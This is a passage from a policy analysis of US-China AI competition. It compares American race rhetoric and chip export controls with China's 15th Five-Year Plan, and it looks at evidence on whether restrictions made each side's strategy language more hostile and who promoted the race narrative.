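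On the same day, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

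The terms of the accord that these reporters described concern how American companies run themselves and do not include export controls. Trump separately rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The 2021 commission had wanted a regular dialogue with China on the challenges of AI, even though it also talked of winning.

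### Two ways to win

| Document | What would count as winning | Restrictions proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commission report, March 2021 | Chips two generations ahead of China's; security agencies ready to use AI by 2025 | Joint controls on lithography machines; certificates and reports for the best AI chips |
| Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | The largest possible lead in certain technologies, such as advanced chips | Stronger export controls, with no details |
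| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | The best technology, and leadership on global norms | Protection against spies; closer screening of foreign investment |
| Action plan, July 2025 | The largest AI ecosystem, with American AI as the world's standard | Location checks on chips; controls on parts of chipmaking machines; pressure on allies |
| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | American technology and standards leading the world | Trade with China limited to goods that are not sensitive |
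| Trump's memorandum, June 2026 | A lasting military and intelligence advantage | Protection against the copying of models |
| Order and accord, September 2026 | Faster development, with companies policing themselves | Voluntary internal controls and audits |

The same chip sale can be a loss by one of the two measures of winning and a gain by the other. Suppose a Chinese internet company wants to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips. If winning means having the largest possible lead, the sale is a loss for the United States because it gives a Chinese company more computing power. But the sale may be a gain if the goal is for the world to build on American technology, because the company's engineers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and Huawei would lose an order that would have helped pay for its next chip.

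Both Biden's officials and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could say they were trying to win the race. The officials used the first argument to support tighter controls, and Lutnick used the second when he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Lutnick's argument does not appear in his own government's action plan, which weakens it. The plan treats exports as a way to keep allies from depending on China, and treats computing power in the hands of adversaries as a danger. Lutnick applied the reasoning about allies to China, which the plan treats as an adversary. Whether that makes sense depends on whether Chinese companies would keep using American chips even though their government wants them to stop.

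The shift from one measure to the other between 2021 and 2026 was also uneven. The action plan combines both, and the memorandum of June 2026 is mostly about the military lead. An administration that holds both views can restrict chips one month and sell them the next without changing its language. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "race" alone whether an administration will restrict chips or sell them.

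The two aims are easier to combine outside China. The remote-access rule's exemption for American cloud companies serves both, because American technology still spreads to countries such as Singapore while American companies keep a closer watch on who uses the chips. Singapore also gets its data centres, but it has less say over who owns them than the word "sovereign" suggested in India.

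## How do Chinese strategy documents describe AI competition with the United States?

Chinese planners write mostly about what China cannot yet make, how widely it should use AI, and how it should withstand pressure from abroad, while American officials write openly about a race and about winning it. Chinese planners usually allude to the United States without naming it, using words such as "hegemony" and "long-arm jurisdiction". How much they write about competition depends on whether they are addressing Chinese officials, the armed forces or foreigners.

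### How to read a Chinese plan

China's five-year plans are the most authoritative of these documents. The Communist Party's Central Committee approves a proposal, officials expand it into an outline, and the legislature passes the outline. For the 15th Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Party adopted its proposal on 23 October 2025 and the legislature approved the outline on 12 March 2026. The outline guides policies on industry, technology, trade and investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

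Foreign readers depend heavily on translators. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made its own annotated translation, CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), because its translation manager thought the official English version "glosses over much of the nuance". Translations of the phrase *daguo boyi* differ. CSET's version uses "the game being played between the great powers". EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, from a project on Chinese legal reform, uses "major-country rivalry", and Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a machine translation, uses "great power competition". *Boyi* is also the word for "game" in the Chinese term for "game theory", where games do not have to be zero-sum.

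The Chinese term for self-reliance in technology is *keji zili ziqiang*, literally standing on one's own feet and making oneself strong. It means that foreign suppliers can no longer stop Chinese industry by refusing to sell. Chinese officials and journalists use *ka bozi*, or "neck-strangling", for technologies over which foreign suppliers still have this power. The five-year plans usually use the plainer term "key core technologies".

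Planners intend to acquire these technologies through the "new whole-nation system" (*xinxing juguo tizhi*), in which the state gathers laboratories, universities, companies and money for one national task, as it did in the 1960s to build an atomic bomb. The system is "new" because it now includes markets and private companies. The government may publish a technical problem and give the project to whoever offers the best solution. It may also set several Chinese teams to work on the same problem and back the fastest, a method planners call "horse racing".

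### From leading the world to using AI everywhere

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set goals for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It states a wish to lead more plainly than any of the other Chinese texts, and it predates the ZTE ban and the American chip controls that followed.

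The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Xi (2026) said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* that China's "core smart economy industries" were already worth that much, though the two categories may not cover the same industries.

In an April 2025 speech on AI, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, to face up to China's gaps in basic theory, advanced chips and basic software, and to use the whole-nation system to close them. He wanted a head start in AI, but he also called for early-warning systems against its risks and research aimed at practical uses.

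Four months later the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which instructed ministries and provinces on putting AI into the rest of the economy. The targets were for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet these targets whether it was ahead of the United States or behind.

The 15th Plan extends AI Plus to science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for AI to forecast wind and solar output, help diagnose patients in local clinics, and run robots in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) singles out the closer integration of AI with other digital technology as a change from the previous plan.

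### The 14th and 15th Plans compared

The 14th Five-Year Plan covered 2021 to 2025. The comparison below uses CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021) and the EUCLERA translation of its successor.

| Subject | 14th Plan, March 2021 | 15th Plan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The outside world | "Peace and development are still the themes of the age", despite "unilateralism, protectionism, and hegemony" | Hegemony a greater threat, rivalry between major countries more intense; no sentence on peace and development in this passage |
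| China's prospects | "An important period of strategic opportunity" | Opportunities "alongside risks and challenges" |
| Chips | One of several frontier fields, with AI and brain science | First on the list of technologies that call for "unconventional measures" |
| AI | Basic theory, dedicated chips, open-source platforms for developers | High-performance chips and their software, computing clusters, agents, use in every sector |
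| Research spending | To grow by more than 7 percent a year | The same |
| Core digital industries | 10 percent of the economy by 2025 | 12.5 percent by 2030 |

The best-known phrase in the 15th Plan is *chaochanggui cuoshi*, which most translators render as "extraordinary measures" and EUCLERA as "unconventional measures". Planners promise to use these measures to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. They want these breakthroughs along the "full chain" because a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips is still vulnerable if its machines or chemicals come from abroad. IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict, calls the order "vague but important".

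The wording is vague because nobody has defined the measures. The planners come closest in the same passage, where they list methods that include prizes, special arrangements for assigning talent, and subsidies that the state pays only after a project succeeds.

The Plan places AI in the next section, among the scientific frontiers, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, rather than on the list of six pressing needs. The urgency concerns the equipment and materials that AI needs. The equivalent list in 2021, written during the pandemic, covered infectious diseases, medicines and medical equipment, key components and materials, and oil and gas. Chips were then a frontier field alongside AI, but five years later planners had moved them to the top of the urgent list while AI stayed among the frontier fields.

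The Plan aims to "continuously strengthen competitive advantages in rare earths, rare metals, and superhard materials". This goal appears in a passage on making Chinese supply chains more resilient, but it covers much the same goods that China has restricted since 2023. China also has its own uses for them. Elsewhere, the Plan calls for commercial production of semiconductors made from gallium oxide and diamond, the best-known superhard material. It also calls for more exploration and stockpiling of minerals that China lacks.

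The Plan's passages on foreign restrictions are short. In the chapter on national security, planners write that "efforts to counter sanctions, interference, and 'long-arm jurisdiction' will be strengthened". In the chapter on trade, they promise to "improve the export control system" in the same sentence as help for companies hurt by trade disputes. They do not describe when China would use these tools, which existing laws and lists already do. The Plan tells officials to keep developing those laws and lists.

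The political scientist Minxin Pei compared the Party proposals behind the two Plans and found them similar in substance (Pei 2025). In Pei's account, the Party adopted a development strategy centred on security in October 2020 and has kept to it, though its view of the outside world has become gloomier. The South China Morning Post, however, reported that technological self-reliance had become a major goal of a five-year plan for the first time in at least a decade. Both accounts can be right, because self-reliance was already a "strategic support for national development" in 2021 and has since been added to the list of main objectives.

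The government kept its minimum target for growth in research spending at 7 percent, which also favours Pei's view. If "extraordinary measures" meant a sudden, large increase in funding, the target would probably have risen, although the government could still spend a larger share of the same total on chips.

Chinese planners now seem more pessimistic about the world but more confident in China. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes researcher Meicen Sun recalling that five years earlier, Chinese science officials still felt they were "doing the catching up". DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that this plan is the first since the 2022 chip controls and since today's kind of AI became popular. Comparing it with the previous plan is therefore not enough to show which development changed the wording.

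### General AI

Americans who believe in a race to AGI looked in China's 15th Five-Year Plan for signs that China had joined it, and found only a brief mention. In the chapter on computing power and algorithms, planners encourage work on agents, robots and other branches of AI, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. But an online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, argues that officials who give AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages probably do not understand what it would mean.

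Both interpretations assume that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, means what Americans mean by AGI. It can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many kinds of task, unlike a program that only recognises faces. Chinese AI plans have used the term since 2017, and the Politburo called for attention to it in April 2023, so its appearance in 2026 was less of a turning point than Trivium suggests.

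In a second reference, easy to miss because it is in a box on brain science, planners want to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". They also promise feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which China would need if it pursued AGI the way the leading American companies have, by training ever larger models.

The Chinese planners give no date, budget or definition for general AI, and they do not suggest that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. An American commission based its 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project" on the idea that it would.

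China could have a secret programme that its published plans don't mention. DeepSeek and Alibaba are more explicit than the government, and both have named AGI as their goal. Xi also seems to have thought about very capable machines. In Shanghai in July 2026, he asked how people were to "get along with thinking machines" and called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Chinese leaders most likely gave general AI half a sentence because they regard it as one promising line of research among several, and have so far set their deadlines for other things.

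### What planners ask of the armed forces

The 15th Plan describes competition much more concretely in its part on defence. Planners want to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities", meaning drones and other systems that use AI, and defences against similar enemy systems. They call the wider change "intelligentisation". It follows mechanisation, which gave armies engines and armour, and informatisation, which gave them networks and sensors. Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, describes the move to "intelligentised" warfare as the Plan's military priority. In the 14th Plan, planners had already asked the army to pursue all three changes together.

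The army is supposed to reach its next set of goals by its centenary in August 2027, but CSET's translators have never found an authoritative list of them. The stated aim for nuclear and other strategic weapons is "global strategic balance and stability". "Balance" is more modest than the "overmatch" President Trump asked of American forces in June 2026. But the same chapter also tells the army to "maintain the initiative", and planners who wanted superiority might still prefer to describe their aim as balance.

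In the passage most relevant to export controls, the Plan calls for China to "improve the channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from the civilian sector. This policy, earlier known as military-civil fusion, helped motivate the October 2022 chip controls. The Plan shows that American officials did not invent the policy, but it doesn't show how much technology the Chinese army actually gets from companies such as Alibaba. The policy is not entirely unique to China, since Trump's memorandum also pressed American agencies to adopt private companies' AI models quickly.

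### What Chinese leaders tell foreigners

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI action plan, the Chinese government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese plan asked countries to share technology, agree on standards, help poorer countries build their own AI, and work through the United Nations. Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body for AI cooperation the same day.

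A year later, Xi attended the conference in person for the first time and announced that the new body now existed and was based in Shanghai, according to Vaid (2026) in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he said.

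Xi directly mentioned the United States only once, in a friendly reference to the workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire where scientists first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence 70 years earlier. He asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" without naming the United States. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) connects this request to the American-led restrictions on technology for China. The following month, China also stretched the concept when it opened a national security investigation into imported printers.

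DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes the conference as a chance for China to "pitch an alternate model for global AI development". The pitch succeeds if other countries join Chinese institutions and use Chinese systems. American officials had made a rival offer in India five months earlier, so the two governments are competing for some of the same partners, even when one of them speaks only of harmony.

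Cooperative language is most common in texts for foreigners, but it also appears in domestic documents. The 15th Plan includes the new international body, joint work on technical standards and help for poorer countries. It also asks Chinese regulators to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, register algorithms and assess their security. The official English text of Xi's Shanghai speech does not contain the word "competition", whereas the Plan tells Chinese officials to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition".

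### Diffusion or primacy?

Some analysts think China mainly wants diffusion, the spread of AI through its economy. The Tony Blair Institute describes the Plan as "first and foremost a domestic-policy blueprint", but says its "all-out focus on AI deployment" could change the terms of technological competition. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, published by the Berlin think tank MERICS, Arcesati also sees a programme of self-reliance and diffusion, along with "a lot of hype".

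Most of the evidence for this reading is in the targets, which concern how many people and companies use AI and how large the digital industries become. Chinese planners also have domestic reasons to want wider use. They admit to weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, and a changing population, and they hope new technology will bring growth.

Other analysts think China is seeking primacy, even though its strategy documents refer to practical uses and shared benefits. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, expects China to use high-tech exports to build economic and military strength at the frontier, "threatening US technological primacy". The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, says the Plan contains an "architecture for sustained confrontation" of export controls, anti-sanctions law, stockpiles and joint planning of the economy and defence.

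These analysts can also point to the planners' wording. Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)* translates the Party proposal as calling on China to "seize the commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. The final Plan calls on it to "seize strategic advantages" in those applications. Planners also want a "leading or co-leading position globally in more fields". The State Council had already set the goal of making China the world's main AI centre in 2017.

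The primacy reading is weakest where it holds that China conceals its aim. Most of the evidence comes from documents that the government published, so foreign officials can read them to learn whether China hopes to lead in technology. The documents leave open whether China needs the United States to fall behind. "Co-leading" suggests that it does not, although the word may only reflect what planners thought possible by 2030. Bruegel's argument is also largely about effects. China could end American primacy by growing richer and more skilled, whatever its leaders intended.

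China's policy on rare earths is hard to explain if its strategy is about spreading the use of AI. A stronger hold on these minerals preserves China's power over foreign buyers but does not help put AI into village clinics. The 2026 countermeasures against two American rare earth companies are consistent with preserving that power.

The two readings also partly overlap. A country that used AI in every factory and office would be richer, and could afford a stronger army and more research. American officials made a similar argument when they defined winning as having the largest AI ecosystem. The clearest way to tell the two aims apart would be to see how China divides scarce chips and money between enormous training clusters and ordinary applications. So far, Chinese planners have promised only to study whether to build the largest clusters.

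## Do the restrictions make the strategy documents more hostile?

American restrictions changed how Chinese officials write about technology. The evidence for this is good for 2018 and 2019, when the United States acted against ZTE and Huawei, and weaker for the chip controls that followed. There is much less evidence that Chinese restrictions changed how Americans write about it. American officials and executives were talking about an AI race with China years before China first required export licences for gallium. The influence also ran the other way, as a strategy document helped bring about the American chip controls of October 2022.

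### Who turned hostile first

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (August 2026) comes closest to testing which side provoked the other. The study used Google's Gemini, a language model, to classify more than 100,000 Chinese and American documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each side characterised the other. It then used the resulting daily record to identify when the language turned hostile and to look for what came before.

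American texts had long expressed uncertainty about what China wanted, but this steadily gave way to a conviction that China was a competitor or a "revisionist" power, one that wants to overturn the existing international order. The researchers date the lasting adversarial turn to March 2018 in American language and May 2019 in Chinese language.

They then used time-series models, which predict later values from earlier ones, to compare explanations for China's hostility towards the United States. Confrontational statements by the United States predicted greater hostility from Chinese officials afterwards. How much those officials wrote about national pride, China's growing strength or its interests did not predict it.

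Suppose American officials spend a week accusing China of stealing technology. Such a model tests, roughly, whether Chinese texts then become more hostile than recent Chinese texts alone would predict. If that happens often enough over 25 years, American statements help to predict Chinese ones.

This does not show that the restrictions make the strategy documents more hostile. The study covers the whole relationship, including what the two governments say about trade, Taiwan and each other's armed forces, so the hostile turns may owe little to AI. In March 2018 President Trump announced tariffs on Chinese goods, about three weeks before the ZTE ban. In May 2019 the United States raised tariffs and put Huawei on the Entity List within a week. The dates alone cannot separate the effect of technology restrictions from that of the trade war.

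The researchers also measured American statements but not export controls, and the two usually come together. When American officials publish a new rule, they explain it and often criticise China in the explanation. If Chinese texts become more hostile the following week, Chinese officials may be responding to the criticism, the rule or both. This supports the claim a little, because the restrictions may have caused some of the effect that the study attributes to American statements, though the results don't show how much.

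Prediction also does not prove causation. Both governments might be reacting to the same event, such as a failed round of trade talks, with American officials quicker to comment. The models also explain only Beijing's posture. For there to be a feedback loop, Chinese actions must also make American documents more hostile.

*MDAF* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate words from actions. It uses a language model to analyse texts about China from the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The model splits each text into events, each with a government that acts and a target. It then labels a warning or condemnation as "verbal conflict" and a new restriction as "material conflict". It records the reason the government gave, such as a threat or an economic interest, and whether the measure was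 intended, planned or already in force.

They found that after 2017 the United States justified its economic policy towards China more by citing threats, but still signalled cooperation frequently. A single hostility score would hide that combination. Their coding could also show whether hostile public language tends to come before or after a restriction.

Published texts can be milder than officials' private views. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a January 2025 passage in which Axios reporters described their private conversations with senior Biden officials. The officials had talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but "every background conversation" came back to beating China. Biden's AI memorandum, issued three months earlier, did not name China in setting out his objectives.

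### What ZTE and Huawei changed

The best evidence that restrictions change strategy documents comes from Chinese newspapers. For *Driven to Self-Reliance*, Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025) collected 482,220 articles published between 2005 and 2021 with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in the title. Official newspapers are useful evidence because the state uses them to tell its employees what to think. Some, such as the Central Party School's Study Times, are written mainly for officials.

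The researchers counted two groups of terms month by month. One was about security and included "network security" and "data sovereignty". The other was about doing without foreign suppliers and included "chokepoint" and "self-reliance".

The security terms jumped after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how American technology companies had helped the agency spy abroad. The self-reliance terms first rose in April 2018, the month of the ZTE ban, and spiked in May 2019 with the Huawei listing. Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry, compared relying on foreigners for core technology to "begging for alms".

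Before 2018, only security-focused newspapers paid much attention to the danger of being cut off, and they did so only occasionally. Afterwards, general dailies and economic papers took it up too, and terms for international cooperation became less common.

The researchers also counted terms in laws and policies from the Party's Central Committee, the legislature and the cabinet, because newspapers are not strategy documents. Mentions of chokepoints and the "whole-nation system" also rose in these documents from 2018. Xi's speeches on the five-year plans came to emphasize security more too. He connected technology with national security once in his 2015 speech on the 13th Plan. When he introduced the 14th in 2020, he called security "a prerequisite for development".

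Tan and colleagues explain the change as the result of American restrictions settling an existing argument inside the Chinese state. The army and the main planning agency had long worried about foreign technology, while the commerce and foreign ministries wanted access to it. The ZTE ban nearly destroyed a large, partly state-owned company, which made the ministries' position hard to defend. CSIS similarly says the later controls brought into line Chinese organisations that had been less committed to reducing their dependence.

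Xi's leadership is a poor explanation for the shift. RAND, an American research organisation, finds that China's industrial policy under Xi moved from growth and catching up to security, self-reliance and leadership at the frontier. But Xi took over the Party in late 2012, and the newspapers did not change until the Snowden leaks. In March 2013 Xi was still urging scientists to "actively expand exchanges with foreign technology", and network security did not enter his speeches until that August. The balance of power between the two countries is an even poorer explanation, since it does not shift within a month.

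One of the study's supporting arguments is weaker. The researchers treat the burst of Chinese trade laws in 2020 and 2021 as a sign that the American restrictions surprised Beijing, but public consultation on the most important of these laws, the Export Control Law, had begun in 2017.

Their data also end ten months before the chip controls of October 2022, and calling for Chinese chips is different from calling the United States an enemy. If both studies have their dates right, demands for self-reliance rose sharply a full year before Chinese language about the United States became lastingly adversarial. The restrictions may have made China feel vulnerable before they made it hostile.

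Georgetown's CSET helped the researchers collect their data. One of the researchers, Abraham Newman, had grants from the Open Society, Hewlett and Charles Koch foundations.

### Aims that came before the controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States tried to cut it off. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) points to the national chip fund of 2014 and to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015 that called for breakthroughs in Chinese chip design. FDD supports the controls and would like to clear them of blame for China's chip drive, but these dates are a matter of record. It goes too far when it says that Xi's demand for self-reliance is "not a response to U.S. policy", because the drive became more urgent and spread further across the Chinese state after the U.S. sanctions on ZTE. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus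 from Allied Chip Export Controls* similarly concludes that the controls accelerated a long-standing drive.

Made in China 2025 also shows why counting words can mislead. Dohmen (2025), in testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, noted that public discussion of the plan in China had declined since 2018, but its core objectives remained central to policy. A researcher who measured only how often officials mentioned the plan would conclude that China had become less ambitious.

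American worry about China is older than the controls too. The political scientist Mokry compared how the two governments had described their national interests since the 2008 financial crisis. The Chinese government increasingly emphasised a leading role in the world, while the American government became more concerned about its security and economic standing. AI became part of that worry in July 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, American technology and defence circles noticed immediately. CSIS and the contractor Booz Allen soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic.

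The order of events looks like this:

| Date | Language | Restrictions around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | China's chip fund and Made in China 2025 | United States blocks Xeon sales to Chinese military supercomputing centres |
| July 2017 | China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 | No broad American chip controls |
| March 2018 | American statements turn lastingly adversarial | Tariffs the same month; ZTE ban in April |
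| April 2018 | Chinese newspapers call for self-reliance | ZTE ban the same month |
| May 2019 | Chinese statements turn lastingly adversarial | Huawei listing and higher tariffs the same month |
| March 2021 | American commission proposes holding back Chinese chipmaking | Broad chip controls 19 months later |
| July 2025 | American action plan seeks "global dominance" in AI | United States lets Nvidia resume H20 sales |
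| November 2025 | American security strategy hopes for a "mutually advantageous" relationship | Both governments suspend restrictions |
| March 2026 | China's 15th Plan promises "extraordinary measures" on chips | The truce is still in force |

China's rhetoric changed in the same month as American restrictions in 2018 and 2019. American rhetoric tended to change before the restrictions, and in July 2025 it pointed in the opposite direction from the policy. The American strategy of November 2025, published weeks after Trump met Xi in Busan, was unusually warm, but Chinese planners kept their urgent language about chips through the truce. That makes sense if they expected the truce to be temporary, and it is a reason to doubt that easing a few restrictions would soon soften Chinese plans.

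### How a report became a rule

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed in 2021 to slow the development of Chinese industries with defence uses. Transformer argues that the commission influenced the Biden administration's staffing and policy. It cites WIRED's reporting to trace the October 2022 controls to a few people whose careers had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Jason Matheny had worked on the commission and, earlier, on existential risk at Oxford. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan became technology advisers in the White House.

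Documents can therefore cause restrictions, and the first document in this sequence was Chinese. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. This alarmed American officials, and Congress created the commission the following year. When BIS wrote the rule, it listed the 2030 goal among its reasons. None of these steps involved a Chinese export control. An American who read the 2017 plan could have come to favour the US controls even if China had never restricted gallium exports.

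The influence of the commission's text is harder to judge. BIS went well beyond the mild controls on AI chips that the commissioners had proposed. The officials who drafted the policy might also have reached the same view without the report, because they had already studied the subject for years and the sanctions on Russia had since raised Sullivan's hopes for export controls.

In the summer of 2025, race language in a US strategy document did not lead to tighter chip controls. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the White House's July action plan as treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". That same summer, the administration reopened sales of the H20 chip to China as part of a bargain over magnets.

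By September, people on every side of the chip question were arguing in terms of the race. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) covered an event where Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said selling the chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su of AMD agreed that the most advanced chips should stay controlled, but wanted to get AI built on American technology "out into the world". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, put beating China ahead of regulating AI.

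### Who promoted the race

Companies had been making such arguments for years. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds that industry used the same argument against a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. Later, companies also used it to ask for policies they wanted, as when OpenAI argued that letting AI companies train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security.

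Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the 2025 action plan, with at least one supporting each proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same framing in the submissions of OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic cited China's efforts to build powerful AI with military uses, and Google wrote that policy would decide the outcome of a "global AI competition".

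Politicians also used this language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme in testimony by company leaders and remarks by senators. This is the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes American values and interests. According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who opposes most AI regulation, has said that officials who favour regulation change their minds in private meetings when China comes up, and start saying "we need to beat the Chinese".

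Defence contractors had an even more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that puts AI into war-fighting fastest "wins". Palantir's Alex Karp said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI funding request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This doesn't prove that the companies won contracts because of what their executives said, since if the Pentagon wanted more AI, it would have bought it from companies like these anyway.

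The industry is divided over chips, however. Amodei has called for tighter export controls and warned that China could overtake the United States "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar construction programme to beat China. He soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

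Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, lobbied against stronger controls. Oracle objected to the AI Diffusion Rule. David Sacks, at the White House, sided with Nvidia and thought it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own.

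If companies that want to sell chips and companies that want those sales banned both appeal to the race, the appeal cannot settle whether the government restricts chips. It has more influence where most of the industry wants the same thing, such as cheaper power for data centres, government contracts or lighter rules. The companies also did not control how the government responded to the appeal. They spent years telling Washington that losing to China would be a disaster, and Washington then restricted Nvidia's sales to China, one of the company's largest markets.

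Phenomenal World (2025), a publication on political economy, argues that the reversal of 2025 happened because American technology companies had by then made as much profit as they could from hardware controls and were looking for customers abroad. That fits the action plan's emphasis on exports, but lobbying alone does not explain why sales to China resumed that July, after months of bargaining over rare earths.

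### Do they believe it?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in The Wire China that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed almost the whole narrative of China racing for superintelligence.

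Much of the case that industry persuaded Washington to see AI as a race comes from one small group of people. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Hashim is also the journalist who told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". The academics He and Heeks give more weight to security thinking. Their review of the earlier literature on an "AI cold war" finds that officials and policy experts adopted the framing mainly because AI has military uses, while critics stress the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors.

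Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both researchers close to the chip controls and journalism that attacks the thinking behind them. It funded CSET and RAND, and paid for fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies during Biden's presidency. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this, and supports the centre that employs the article's author. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

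Companies and executives who wanted other things from Washington also spent money. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Altman and Karp each personally gave the same amount. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI.

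Transformer accepts that some who tell the race story are "true believers with legitimate concerns". As evidence, they can point to China's announced goal of leading in AI, its army's preparations for warfare with AI, and its government's attempts to channel civilian technology to that army. NIPP (2026), an American research institute that focuses on national security, argues that the technology race grows out of a real disagreement over how to organise the world. In its view, China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses state power to avoid the obligations, giving its own companies an advantage that foreign ones cannot match. People who hold that view can worry about Chinese AI without being persuaded by lobbyists.

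Investing in a belief is weak evidence of insincerity, since someone who expected what Aschenbrenner's essay predicted would have good reason to start a fund like his. Telling officials things that turn out to be untrue is better evidence. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in government funding. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

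The critics have a strong case about AGI, where American claims go far beyond anything in China's published plans. Their case is weaker if they mean that the whole technological rivalry is a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* uses "fiction" mainly for the stronger versions of the story, in which both countries are racing for global dominance. Even a false story can affect what countries do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, and the 2026 study's finding about confrontational American statements makes that more plausible.

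### Soldiers, voters, DeepSeek and AGI

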